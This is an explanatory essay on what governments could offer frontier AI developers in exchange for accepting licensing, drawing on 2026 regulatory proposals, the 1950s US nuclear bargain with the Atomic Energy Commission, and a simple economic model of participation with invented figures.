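# What governments could offer private AI developers in exchange for accepting licensing

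## What licensing would ask of an AI developer

A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Governments license doctors, nuclear reactors and the sale of new drugs. Since about 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed licences for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, the United States has no such licence. An executive order of June 2026 disclaims any mandatory licence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime for advanced models, but the act is still a bill.

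Governments usually impose licensing by law, and companies must comply or stop operating. In the 1950s, however, the US federal government controlled nuclear technology and drew private firms into a licensed power industry by offering them secret knowledge, leased fuel, subsidies and protection from ruinous damage claims. AI companies already own their technology and raise their own money. Whether a government could strike a similar bargain with them depends first on how great a burden a licence would be.

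### Permission and its near relatives

In public debate, "AI licensing" often refers to weaker measures. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) sorts the main American proposals into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Voluntary testing, the usual American practice so far, belongs on the same list.

| Instrument | What the developer does | Can an official stop the model? |
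|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publishes facts about the model and its tests | No |
| Registration | Files details with the government | Only for failing to file |
| Audit | Lets an outsider check its conduct against a standard | Not unless a law attaches consequences to the result |
| Voluntary testing | Gives officials or evaluators access by agreement | No |
| Licensing | Shows that it meets a standard, then waits for permission | Yes |

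The test, in the last column, is whether an official can refuse permission. An official who can refuse can usually also attach conditions and withdraw the permission later.

A rule's name is a poor guide to whether it requires developers to be licensed. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but only after weighing their costs and benefits, so the registration is really a licence. Guha and colleagues point out that a disclosure duty can also become so expensive that it works as a licensing scheme or even a ban. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a bill that does include licensing, but officials would license the outside organisations that check AI developers, not the developers themselves.

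The frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois are not licences by this test. They rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The accord that six large companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is not a licence either. It centres on independent audits and internal controls. It now has an end-of-December deadline for hiring the auditors, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes it as nonbinding.

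Licences differ in how much discretion they leave officials. An applicant for a vaccine licence knows broadly what to submit, such as laboratory and clinical studies, draft labelling and information about the manufacturer, but agencies decide many export licences case by case. A company can plan more easily for a demanding standard it knows in advance than for case-by-case judgement, even by a lenient official.

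### What the licence could attach to

A government could license a large training run, the release of a finished model, or the company and the data centres it uses. Some proposals combine these options.

Governments could require a licence before a model is released, much as drug and aircraft regulators require approval before a product reaches the public. But Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a licence required only at this point may come too late. Thieves can steal a model before release. Developers also use new models internally and test them with small groups, so a model can have large effects before its public release.

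*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes how a government might license training as well as deployment, borrowing from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types. A firm planning a training run above some large threshold of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models) would first apply for a training authorisation. It would describe the model, give a timeline, estimate how the model's abilities will grow and show that agreed security measures are in place. During the run, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the firm would plan an experiment to meet each one. After the run, the firm would carry out the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document setting out the conditions under which the firm could lawfully deploy it.

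Licensing the company is closer to licensing a bank or a doctor. A 2023 Senate bill from Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required dominant AI platforms to hold a licence to operate and their top executives to certify compliance every year. Microsoft called for licensing both large models and the data centres that host them in its blueprint for regulation, which Guha and colleagues also discuss.

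Whether a licence covers training, release or the company as a whole determines how much a developer stands to lose. A refusal before training wastes little except preparation, though the official has no finished model to examine and must rely on forecasts. A refusal at release wastes the whole cost of training. Salvador put that cost at over $100 million for the most capable models of 2024 and projected $1 billion for a single model by 2027. Losing a company licence could end the business.

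### A gate that binds, and one that does not

In June 2026, two leading developers published plans for federal regulation within about a week of each other. They took opposite positions on whether an official could refuse a developer permission.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposes mandatory testing for models above a compute threshold in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A qualified third party would run the tests, either a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

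Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside the essay, is a more detailed and somewhat softer version of the essay's proposal. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic involved) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Under its enforcement options, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrects a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. One optional safeguard would require the agency to go to court to take any of these steps. Another would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so it would have to rely on the outside evaluator's findings and on breaches of the rules.

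Anthropic's scheme is binding, but its lighter versions are more like a veto than a licence. The FAA must certify an airliner before it can enter service. Under the framework's lighter options, a developer may deploy a model until an agency or a judge stops it, so a slow agency would not delay deployment as it does in aviation.

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 would not let the government veto a model's release. It would eventually require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026) pays closest attention to the lack of a veto in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision markup for the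 Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

Khan concludes that such an arrangement would in practice be a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule attached, and "not really a gate". The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and how it responded. Khan thinks publicity and liability could work for most risks but would come too late for catastrophes. The deadline makes things worse because permission becomes automatic once it passes, so the requirement is weakest when the agency has too much to do. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

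Khan notes in OpenAI's favor that the design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and the public. Real licensing can also have deadlines. The 1938 drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to refuse a new drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days after the thalidomide disaster. Unlike CAISI, however, the drug agency could refuse within its time limit.

### The price to the developer

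Delay is the burden developers would notice first. They would have to wait for a first approval, and might have to wait again when they update a model. Companies update their models often, to fix faults and to keep up with changing conditions, and an update can change how a model behaves, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need fresh approval. Guha and colleagues see this as a particular problem for licensing, because the rule could delay updates that fix faults as well as those that introduce new dangers. They also doubt that anyone can write a good standard for releasing a model without considering how it will be used, since a general-purpose model has no single use that a test could imitate in the way a crash test imitates real crashes. Vague standards would add to the delay because developers would spend longer arguing with the regulator.

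Licensing would also bring compliance work. Anthropic proposes that developers publish a safety framework, a report with each significant new model and a wider risk report every six months. They would also certify their compliance each year, report critical incidents within 15 days, hire an independent evaluator and regularly test their own defences. Anthropic is a developer proposing rules for itself, so a regulator's list would probably be at least as long.

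A licence would also require a developer to show secrets to outsiders. Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and question its staff, under a duty to keep matters such as model design and cost confidential. This access could lead to theft of a model, as well as embarrassment or lost advantage, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. Evaluators would not always need the weights, but every extra person with privileged access to a model's systems is another possible source of leaks. Salvador therefore wants the regulator to have its own information and personnel security before any approval scheme begins.

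The greatest burden of licensing is the risk that the government refuses a licence, and in 2026 developers faced similar restrictions without any licensing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including foreign employees of American companies, from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A day later Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, which delayed the wider launch until July.

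Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these episodes amount to licensing in all but name. The White House disagrees. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told reporters (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Both are partly right. An official did, in effect, refuse Anthropic, but no standing rule made release without permission unlawful, and no published standard explained how to get permission. This may be worse for a developer than a licence, because the developer risks refusal without the certainty that an approval can bring.

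Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could weigh most on developers with fewer resources and consolidate the market around a few rich ones. A licence might therefore burden a large company and still strengthen its position against its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023, though that does not prove a selfish motive. A government that offers a large developer a reward for accepting a licence should count the protection from competition as part of that reward.

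### Why ask, when Congress can command

The courts would probably let Congress require a licence without offering companies anything in return. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reviews the likely constitutional challenges and concludes that requiring approval before release could survive them. The reasons for seeking companies' consent are mostly practical.

AI companies know more about their models than the government does. According to Khan, the government lacks what a serious evaluation needs: access to the models, the latest testing methods, and the people who understand both. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress towards improving themselves, so an official judging a model on those points will depend heavily on what its maker chooses to explain. A statute can compel a company to hand over documents, but it is much harder to compel engineers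 to volunteer that the documents leave out the important experiment. Unsanctioned internal use of a model is even harder to police, and Salvador counts it among the main obstacles to approval schemes.

Cooperation could give developers too much influence over their own regulation. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, accepts that developers hold the technical expertise but insists that companies which might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules. Khan argues that whoever defines a test of dangerous capability also defines what counts as dangerous. If developers supply the tests, the result may be regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to control, even if the law looks strict.

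Companies can also fight a licensing bill before it passes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This suggests that a law passes more easily when the industry finds it acceptable, though it does not show that lobbying defeated the stronger bills.

After a licensing bill passes, companies can challenge it in court. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a munition that required an export licence. A programmer named Bernstein challenged the requirement as a restraint on speech, and a federal district court agreed. The Supreme Court never settled the question. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not their weights, and they see administrative law as the larger difficulty. An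 agency would need clear new authority from Congress, and its ordinary rule-making procedures may be too slow for the technology. Even a lawsuit the government wins could delay licensing by years. A company that has agreed to the terms in return for something it values has less reason to sue.

A developer's last resort against licensing is to leave the country. A licence on training binds only those who train within the country, so a developer could in principle train abroad. A licence on release is harder to escape because it can cover anyone who wants to sell to American customers, and data centres are hard to move. The threat to leave is therefore weaker than it sounds, but a government that regards AI as a strategic industry may not want to risk developers leaving.

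All this gives a government reason to offer developers something of value in exchange for accepting control. It might promise to pay damages that a developer would otherwise owe (an indemnity), set a legal maximum on those damages (a liability cap), or grant immunity from some lawsuits to companies that meet stated conditions (a safe harbour). It might also provide compute, help with security, or override differing state laws with a single federal one (preemption). Each of these inducements has a drawback for the public, sometimes a hidden one. For example, a company that no longer bears the full loss from an accident may take less care to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard.

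A developer will accept only if the licence and the inducement together leave it at least as well off as turning the offer down. Economists call this the participation condition, and they call what the developer gets by refusing its outside option. A developer that expects to release its models freely if it refuses will want a great deal, while one that expects another order like the one of 12 June may settle for less.

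## The American nuclear bargain of 1954 and 1957

In the early 1950s, an American company could not run a nuclear reactor independently of the federal government, which held a monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* forbade private ownership of any plant that produced fissionable material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), owned those plants, except for research facilities too small to produce enough material for a bomb. It also owned all the fissionable material in the country. Private researchers who lawfully made some were entitled to compensation but could not retain ownership of it.

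Before 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission could in theory license a peaceful use of atomic energy, once it had reported on that use and Congress had been in session for another ninety days. But except in research, no licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material. Uranium-fuelled reactors produce plutonium as they run, so power companies had nothing useful to apply for. When Congress opened the industry in 1954, a licence permitted something that had been unlawful, which gave the offer much of its value. A licence for AI developers would lack that appeal because their work is already lawful.

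Secrecy rules also kept companies out. The 1946 Act created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered information on atomic weapons, making fissionable material and using it for power. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States risked the death penalty. An engineer at an electricity company could not lawfully read most of what the AEC knew about power reactors without a clearance, so the company could hardly judge whether a reactor was worth building.

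### Opening the monopoly

Some companies offered to build reactors with their own money. In 1950 Charles Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company proposed that Monsanto design, build and run reactors that would make both electricity and plutonium, which the AEC then needed for weapons. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor as regulator, the idea appealed to industry because companies would see classified technical information and could offset the high cost of nuclear electricity by selling plutonium to the government.

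The AEC answered in January 1951 with a programme that let selected companies study its reactor data and gave security clearances to some of their technical staff. In return, each group of companies had to report on the kind of reactor it thought feasible. This exchange of secrets for work the government wanted was a small version of the later bargain.

Companies still could not own reactors. When the AEC agreed in 1953 to fund a 60-megawatt demonstration plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, it therefore kept title to the reactor, while the Duquesne Light Company owned the turbine and bought steam from the AEC. That summer the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, heard from more than fifty witnesses. Companies wanted access to the data, and most witnesses thought the industry would need government help. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that companies were not prepared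 to pay the full cost of development.

The government wanted a nuclear industry before companies had much commercial reason to build one, so permission alone was unlikely to be enough to attract them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change of policy mainly to the Cold War. Forecasters expected the country to need nuclear electricity eventually, but not soon. Officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would win influence abroad by taking the lead in civilian reactors.

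### What the 1954 Act offered

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own reactors, but only under licence. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could issue a commercial licence, under section 103, only after finding in writing that a type of reactor was developed enough to have practical value for industry. Until then, a company could apply under section 104 for a research and development licence, which could cover a reactor meant to demonstrate that value. No design had yet been shown to have that value, so section 104 was the practical route for the early power plants.

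Congress told the AEC to impose only the minimum regulation on research reactors needed to protect safety and national security. Commercial licences carried more conditions. The applicant had to serve a useful purpose in proportion to the nuclear material it used, follow the AEC's safety standards and hand over whatever technical information the AEC thought necessary for safety or defence. The licence would last up to forty years and could be renewed. The Attorney General would advise on whether it threatened competition. Foreign-controlled companies could not hold a research or commercial licence.

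A company needed a permit to build its reactor, and then a licence to run it once the AEC had found that the finished plant matched the application and the rules. The AEC could revoke a licence for a false statement, for a breach of its terms, or because of newly revealed facts that would have justified refusing it. It could also change the terms of existing licences by making new rules. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could suspend licences, take back fuel or order a plant to keep running, with compensation for the owner. Companies had some protection in return, because anyone whose interests a licensing decision affected could demand a hearing and then go to court.

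Restricted Data stayed secret, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now let companies see much of it through two-year access permits. A company's staff also needed individual clearances. A limited clearance gave access to confidential data, and a full one also covered some secret data. Applicants for a reactor licence had to promise in writing to keep Restricted Data from any employee until investigators had looked into that employee's character, associations and loyalty and the AEC had approved the employee.

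Companies in many industries sought access. The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) told Congress that 1,327 access permits and 20,270 clearances were in force at the end of June 1957. Permit holders had bought more than 22,000 copies of confidential reports and over 5,000 of secret ones. The holders included 153 utilities, 158 makers of metal products, 79 insurance companies and one tobacco company.

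Access to secret information became a weaker inducement as the AEC released more of it. In early 1957 the AEC sped up its review of classified documents, examining about 18,700 and making 9,100 public. Companies could then read the released documents without a permit or a clearance. Releasing them was appropriate for an agency promoting an industry, but it left the AEC with less to offer in exchange.

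The government's ownership of fuel gave the AEC more lasting leverage over companies. Under the 1954 Act, the United States kept title to all fissionable material, which the law now called special nuclear material, so reactor owners in effect leased their fuel. Commercial licensees had to pay for using the fuel and for whatever the reactor consumed, but the AEC could waive the usage charge for research licensees. Nobody could lawfully possess or import such fuel without the AEC's authority. If the AEC revoked a company's licence, it could take the fuel back at once, leaving the reactor useless.

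The government also owned the plutonium that reactors produced, but the AEC had to pay a "fair price" for it and could guarantee that price for up to seven years. In 1957 it promised companies $30 to $45 a gram, depending on the plutonium's composition, for deliveries until mid-1962. This was roughly two and a half to four times the $12 a gram that the AEC estimated plutonium was worth as reactor fuel.

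Not all of that difference should be counted as subsidy, because the government may have been paying partly for something it wanted. The Act required the AEC to consider what the plutonium was worth for the government's intended use. The AEC expected to lower the price towards the fuel value over time. It also promised to process used fuel at a standard charge of $15,300 a day until private plants could do the work at a reasonable price.

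In 1946 Congress banned patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material. In 1954 it narrowed the ban to inventions useful solely in atomic weapons, so companies could patent reactor technology. But an invention made under a contract with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) belonged to the AEC unless the AEC gave up its claim. The AEC could also make the owner of a patent of primary importance to atomic energy license it to other companies for a reasonable royalty. This power covered patents applied for before September 1959, so the first companies to enter the industry could not count on using their patents to keep out competitors.

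**Subsidy.** None of this made a reactor profitable. In January 1955 the AEC announced a power demonstration programme. It offered to do research in its national laboratories, pay companies fixed sums for further research, and waive fuel-use charges for seven years. The companies would pay to build the plants, cover the other running costs, and give the AEC full technical and economic data. Section 169 of the Act, headed "No Subsidy", barred the AEC from paying to build or run licensed reactors except through research arrangements, which helps explain why so much of the help took the form of research.

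### Indemnity came three years later

The 1954 Act did not indemnify companies against accident claims, though short accounts of this history sometimes say it did. It instead required every company that leased fuel to hold the government harmless for any damage caused by the company's use of that fuel. Congress added the indemnity in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, after companies had seen the rest of the offer and found it insufficient.

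The AEC and the industry thought a disastrous accident very unlikely, but neither ruled it out. Early in 1955 the AEC asked insurers to study the problem. The sums were too large for any single insurer, so the insurers formed three pools. Together the pools would offer no more than $60 million of liability cover for each reactor, though according to Walker and Wellock that was far more than any other American industry could buy.

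In March 1957 the AEC gave Congress WASH-740, a study of the possible effects of a major accident at a large reactor. It put the worst case at 3,000 deaths and $7 billion in damage, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's chronology. The private insurance would have covered less than 1% of that damage. The $7 billion figure was uncertain and did not account for how likely such an accident was. The AEC at first opposed writing a fixed sum into the indemnity bill because nobody could reliably estimate what an accident would cost.

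Companies then threatened to halt their reactor projects. H.R. Searing, chairman of Consolidated Edison, said that his company would finish its Indian Point plant near New York City but would not load the fuel until somebody settled the insurance question. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told the Joint Committee that without an indemnity law his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois, and he suggested that manufacturers would leave the field. According to the minutes of an Atomic Energy Commission meeting, the agency's staff had prepared the legislation on the assumption that companies would not build and run reactors without more protection than private insurers could give.

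It is hard to know how seriously to take the threats. Searing and McCune both stood to gain from the law they were asking for, and Congress never tested what they would do without it. By the end of June 1957, before the law passed, private organisations were building ten power reactors or had announced plans to build them, but they may have gone ahead because they expected Congress to act. The threats were also likely to matter to the AEC, because Dresden and Indian Point were being built entirely with private money and the AEC badly wanted such plants as proof that its policy was working.

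Senator Clinton Anderson and Representative Melvin Price proposed that the government provide $500 million of cover for each accident, on top of the $60 million from private insurers. Anderson wanted a limit because he did not want to give the industry unlimited cover, but he chose the figure "rather arbitrarily", in Walker and Wellock's words. Reactor owners had to pay into the scheme as the AEC licensed their plants. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the law as both a limit on the industry's liability and a way to ensure that money would be available to the public up to that limit.

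The combined $560 million would have covered 8% of the damage in the AEC's worst case. Congress could vote more money after an accident, but victims had no guarantee that it would. Companies therefore had more certain protection than the public, although the scheme did give victims a fund that a bankrupt electricity company could not have provided. Congress has since amended the scheme several times and extended it to the end of 2065.

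Anderson added three reforms of reactor licensing to the indemnity bill. They gave a permanent legal footing to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, made its reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed all three but accepted them because it did not want to delay or lose the indemnity. Congress passed the whole package in August 1957.

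### The exchange, item by item

The two laws and the AEC's programmes together produced the following terms for a company building a power reactor in late 1957.

| Subject | What the government gave | What the company gave or accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The right to own and run a reactor | Safety rules, inspection, and a licence that the AEC could change or revoke |
| Information | Access to Restricted Data | Background checks on staff, secrecy, and technical data from its own plant |
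| Fuel | Leased uranium, with use charges waived for seven years in the demonstration programme | Permanent government ownership and the risk of losing the fuel with the licence |
| Plutonium | A guaranteed price well above its value as fuel | Surrender of all the plutonium produced |
| Patents | Patents on civilian reactor technology | Forced licensing of important patents, and AEC ownership of inventions made under its contracts |
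| Research | Laboratory work and fixed payments in the demonstration programme | The capital for the plant and most of its running costs |
| Accidents | $500 million of indemnity per accident | Private insurance of up to $60 million, payments into the scheme, and public hearings |

Several of the government's contributions cost it little at first, because it already had the data, the fuel plants and the power to forbid. The indemnity required no money unless there was an accident. The more visible expenses were the research payments and the high price it paid for plutonium.

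### How far and how fast companies came in

By August 1955, a year after the new Act, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, two of them without government assistance. Walker and Wellock report that the announcements pleased and rather surprised the AEC. Most electricity companies held back because they expected nuclear plants to cost much more than coal or oil plants and saw little chance of an early profit.

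The Democratic majority on the Joint Committee thought the pace was much too slow. In 1956 two of its members, Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield, introduced a bill that would have required the AEC to build six pilot plants of its own, each with a different design. Congress narrowly defeated the bill, but the threat of public construction remained. This put pressure on the AEC to show results through private companies, which left it poorly placed to bargain hard with them.

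In 1962 the AEC reported to President Kennedy that six sizeable power reactors had started operating, two of them without subsidy. Fourteen were running or under construction, and they were still far from competing with ordinary power plants. Five years after Price-Anderson, all the inducements together had produced a small industry with an uncertain future.

The boom in orders came later and had other causes. In 1963 General Electric offered to supply a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers. Electricity companies were also linking their networks, which made very large plants more useful, and they were worried about the cost of cleaning up smoke from coal. They ordered four nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. General Electric and Westinghouse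 lost hundreds of millions of dollars on their fixed-price contracts, so at that stage they were subsidizing the plants themselves.

The argument that the inducements mattered is strongest for the first few plants. They gave companies lawful access, fuel and some help with costs when nobody expected quick profits. They cannot by themselves explain why orders were delayed until the mid-1960s and then rose so fast. The indemnity was in force throughout the boom and may well have been necessary for it, but this is hard to test because no comparable American industry operated without one.

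### What control the AEC gained

On paper, the AEC gained a great deal of control. It decided who could build a reactor, operate one or have fuel. Rules that took effect in February 1957 limited radiation exposure for workers and the public, and an amendment that May made licence holders report radiation incidents promptly. For each reactor, the AEC's staff and outside experts reviewed the site, design, operating plan and safety features before the commissioners decided.

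The technology was too new for standard rules on every part of a reactor, so the AEC judged applications case by case. It would allow construction if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk, and it could leave some safety questions until the plant was finished. Officials knew this approach was open to dispute but saw no other way to license an unproven technology quickly. By the time the AEC decided whether a plant could operate, however, the company had already spent its capital, which must have made a refusal much harder.

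The AEC's other duties affected how firmly it used these powers. In 1954 Congress told it to develop weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from the dangers of nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* describes protecting the public without holding back the industry as a difficult goal. Many at the AEC worried more about holding back the industry. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

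### Promoter and regulator

The conflict became public over a proposed reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A group of electricity companies applied to build it in January 1956, the first application under the demonstration programme. The reactor was a fast breeder, an advanced type designed to produce more fissionable material than it consumes. The AEC's outside experts concluded that they did not have enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public.

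In June, before the AEC had decided on the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the experts' doubts. The AEC then refused to give their report to the governor of Michigan, and said it would give it to the Joint Committee only if the committee kept it confidential. On 2 August the commissioners approved construction by three to one, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

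This dispute led Anderson to attach his licensing reforms to the indemnity bill. He also had the Joint Committee's staff consider whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. They advised against splitting the roles for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. That was a serious objection in a new field where most of the expertise was in one place, and it kept the two roles together for almost two more decades.

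Walker and Wellock find that the AEC's early rules reflected careful use of the science then available, and that the agency openly admitted that accidents could happen, but they criticize its priorities. AEC officials found it easier to assume that somebody would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors, so they gave more urgent attention to getting reactors built.

The boom of the 1960s made this harder to sustain. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and companies complained bitterly. The new plants were also much larger than any already tested in operation. Experts began to fear that if a large reactor lost its cooling water, the fuel could melt and break through the containment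 building. Safety would then depend heavily on emergency cooling systems that had barely been tested.

The AEC was meanwhile moving money from safety research on existing reactor types to developing fast breeders. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor core. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break in the system without reaching the core. The model differed greatly from a real reactor, so the result did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the tests from the public, and even from the Joint Committee, while it hurried out interim rules. When news of the tests emerged, it supported the critics' claim that the AEC cared too much about promoting nuclear power to regulate it properly.

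A new environmental law required federal agencies to consider how their decisions would affect the environment. The AEC, afraid of further delays to licences, read its duties narrowly, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court held that this reading made "a mockery" of the law. The public lost confidence in the AEC partly because the Vietnam War had damaged trust in government generally, but also because the agency's double role made each new dispute look like further evidence of bias.

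James Schlesinger, who became the AEC's chairman that summer, chose not to appeal. In October he told an industry audience that promoting and protecting nuclear power had been justified while it was getting started, but that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's battles and would act as a referee for the public. Congress went further and abolished the AEC. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over responsibility for safety (Walker and Wellock, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024*, 2024).

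## When a company that is already private would accept

In 1954, electricity companies needed the government's knowledge, fuel and permission to build a reactor. A frontier AI developer in 2026 has its own models, staff and capital, and can keep operating without a licence.

A developer that turns down an AI licence goes on training and selling AI models, which is the activity the government wants to control. This differs from the position in 1954, when an electricity company without a reactor licence went on burning coal instead of running a reactor.

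The government can still offer a company things that are hard to get elsewhere, such as a promise to pay damages beyond what any insurer will cover. It can also require licences by law, so a company that refuses one today may have to accept one later with nothing in return.

### The participation condition

Suppose a government offers a company a licence together with an inducement. Let K be the total cost of the licence to the company, including delay and compliance work, and let B be the value of the inducement to the company. Let q be the chance that, if the company refuses, the government later imposes the same licence without the inducement. Let V be the company's profit from AI before the licence and inducement.

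If the company accepts, it gets V + B − K. If it refuses, it keeps V but expects to lose qK, which leaves V − qK. The profit V appears on both sides and cancels out, so the company accepts if

B ≥ (1 − q)K.

In 1954 the profit did not cancel out, because a company without a licence earned nothing from reactors. It would therefore accept if V + B was at least K. AI may be far more profitable than reactors were, but the government cannot offer that profit as an inducement because the developers already have it.

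B measures the inducement's value to the company, which can differ greatly from its cost to the public. The best inducements for a government are those that a company values highly and the government can supply cheaply.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A licence delays a developer's new model by two months, and each month costs the developer $500 million in lost sales and lost ground to rivals. Compliance costs another $200 million. The total, K, is therefore $1.2 billion.

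If the developer is sure that Congress will never impose licensing, q is 0 and the inducement must be worth the full $1.2 billion. If it sees a 75% chance of a compulsory licence, it expects to lose $900 million even if it refuses, so the inducement only has to cover the remaining $300 million.

Much of the cost of delay comes from rivals that keep releasing models in the meantime. Suppose the licence binds them too, so a month's delay costs the developer only $100 million. K then falls to $400 million and, with the same 75% chance of compulsion, the required inducement falls to $100 million.

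| Situation | Cost of accepting | Expected cost of refusing | Smallest acceptable B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of a compulsory licence | $1.2 billion | $0 | $1.2 billion |
| 75% chance of a compulsory licence | $1.2 billion | $900 million | $300 million |
| The same chance, with rivals bound in either case | $400 million | $300 million | $100 million |
| The same chance, with rivals bound only by the later law | $1.2 billion | $300 million | $900 million |

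The simple condition assumes that a licence costs a company the same whether it accepts one now or has one imposed later. The last row drops that assumption. Suppose the government makes its offer to one developer, but any later law would cover the whole industry. Accepting costs the developer $1.2 billion because its rivals remain unlicensed. If it refuses, it faces a 75% chance of a licence that would cost only $400 million, which is an expected cost of $300 million. The inducement must now be worth $900 million, three times as much as before, even though the chance of a later law is the same. A government that wants to keep the inducement small should therefore approach the main developers together.

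The example also ignores time. The longer Congress would take to impose a compulsory licence, the larger the inducement would have to be. If the licence would arrive in three years, and the developer discounts future costs by 10% a year, its $1.2 billion cost is equivalent to about $900 million today. In the second row, this raises the smallest acceptable inducement from $300 million to about $525 million.

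Two further assumptions are that the company cares only about average gains and losses, and that its choice does not affect q. A company that fears a rare but ruinous loss might accept an indemnity that looks too small on average.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) offers some theoretical support for the idea that developers can gain from rules that bind them all. It models companies that invest in turn in one technology. Both can be better off if each invests slightly more than it would choose alone, but the company that moves last gains by breaking an agreement to do so. A binding rule removes that temptation, so the companies may prefer regulation and even seek it out. Companies that build on each other's work differ from direct rivals, so the model is only a rough guide to competition between frontier developers.

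### When one company's refusal depends on the others

A company may also hope that its rivals will accept and that the government will then leave it alone. Dawson and Segerson (2003) analyzed this problem for pollution in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*. In their simplest example, two identical firms each earn $100 and emit 10 units of pollution. A regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a unit if the firms do not make the cut themselves.

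Under the tax, each firm would emit 8 units and keep $64. If both volunteered, they would make the same cuts but pay no tax, and each would keep $96. But one firm can meet the whole target alone by cutting its emissions to 6 units. It then keeps $84, while the other firm makes no cuts and keeps $100. Each firm would rather be the one that does nothing, but if one refuses, the other is still better off volunteering than paying the tax.

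As a result, one firm volunteers and the other free-rides. Dawson and Segerson find the same pattern in a larger industry, where some firms join, the rest do not, and the industry still meets its target. With a stricter target of 12 units, the two-firm example also has an equilibrium in which neither firm volunteers.

Partial participation is less tolerable for AI than for pollution, where a deep cut by one firm can make up for another's inaction, because an accident at one unlicensed AI developer could be catastrophic however careful the others had been. A government should therefore not drop its plans to make licensing compulsory once enough companies have signed up. The threat works best if a company that refuses expects a compulsory licence whatever its rivals do.

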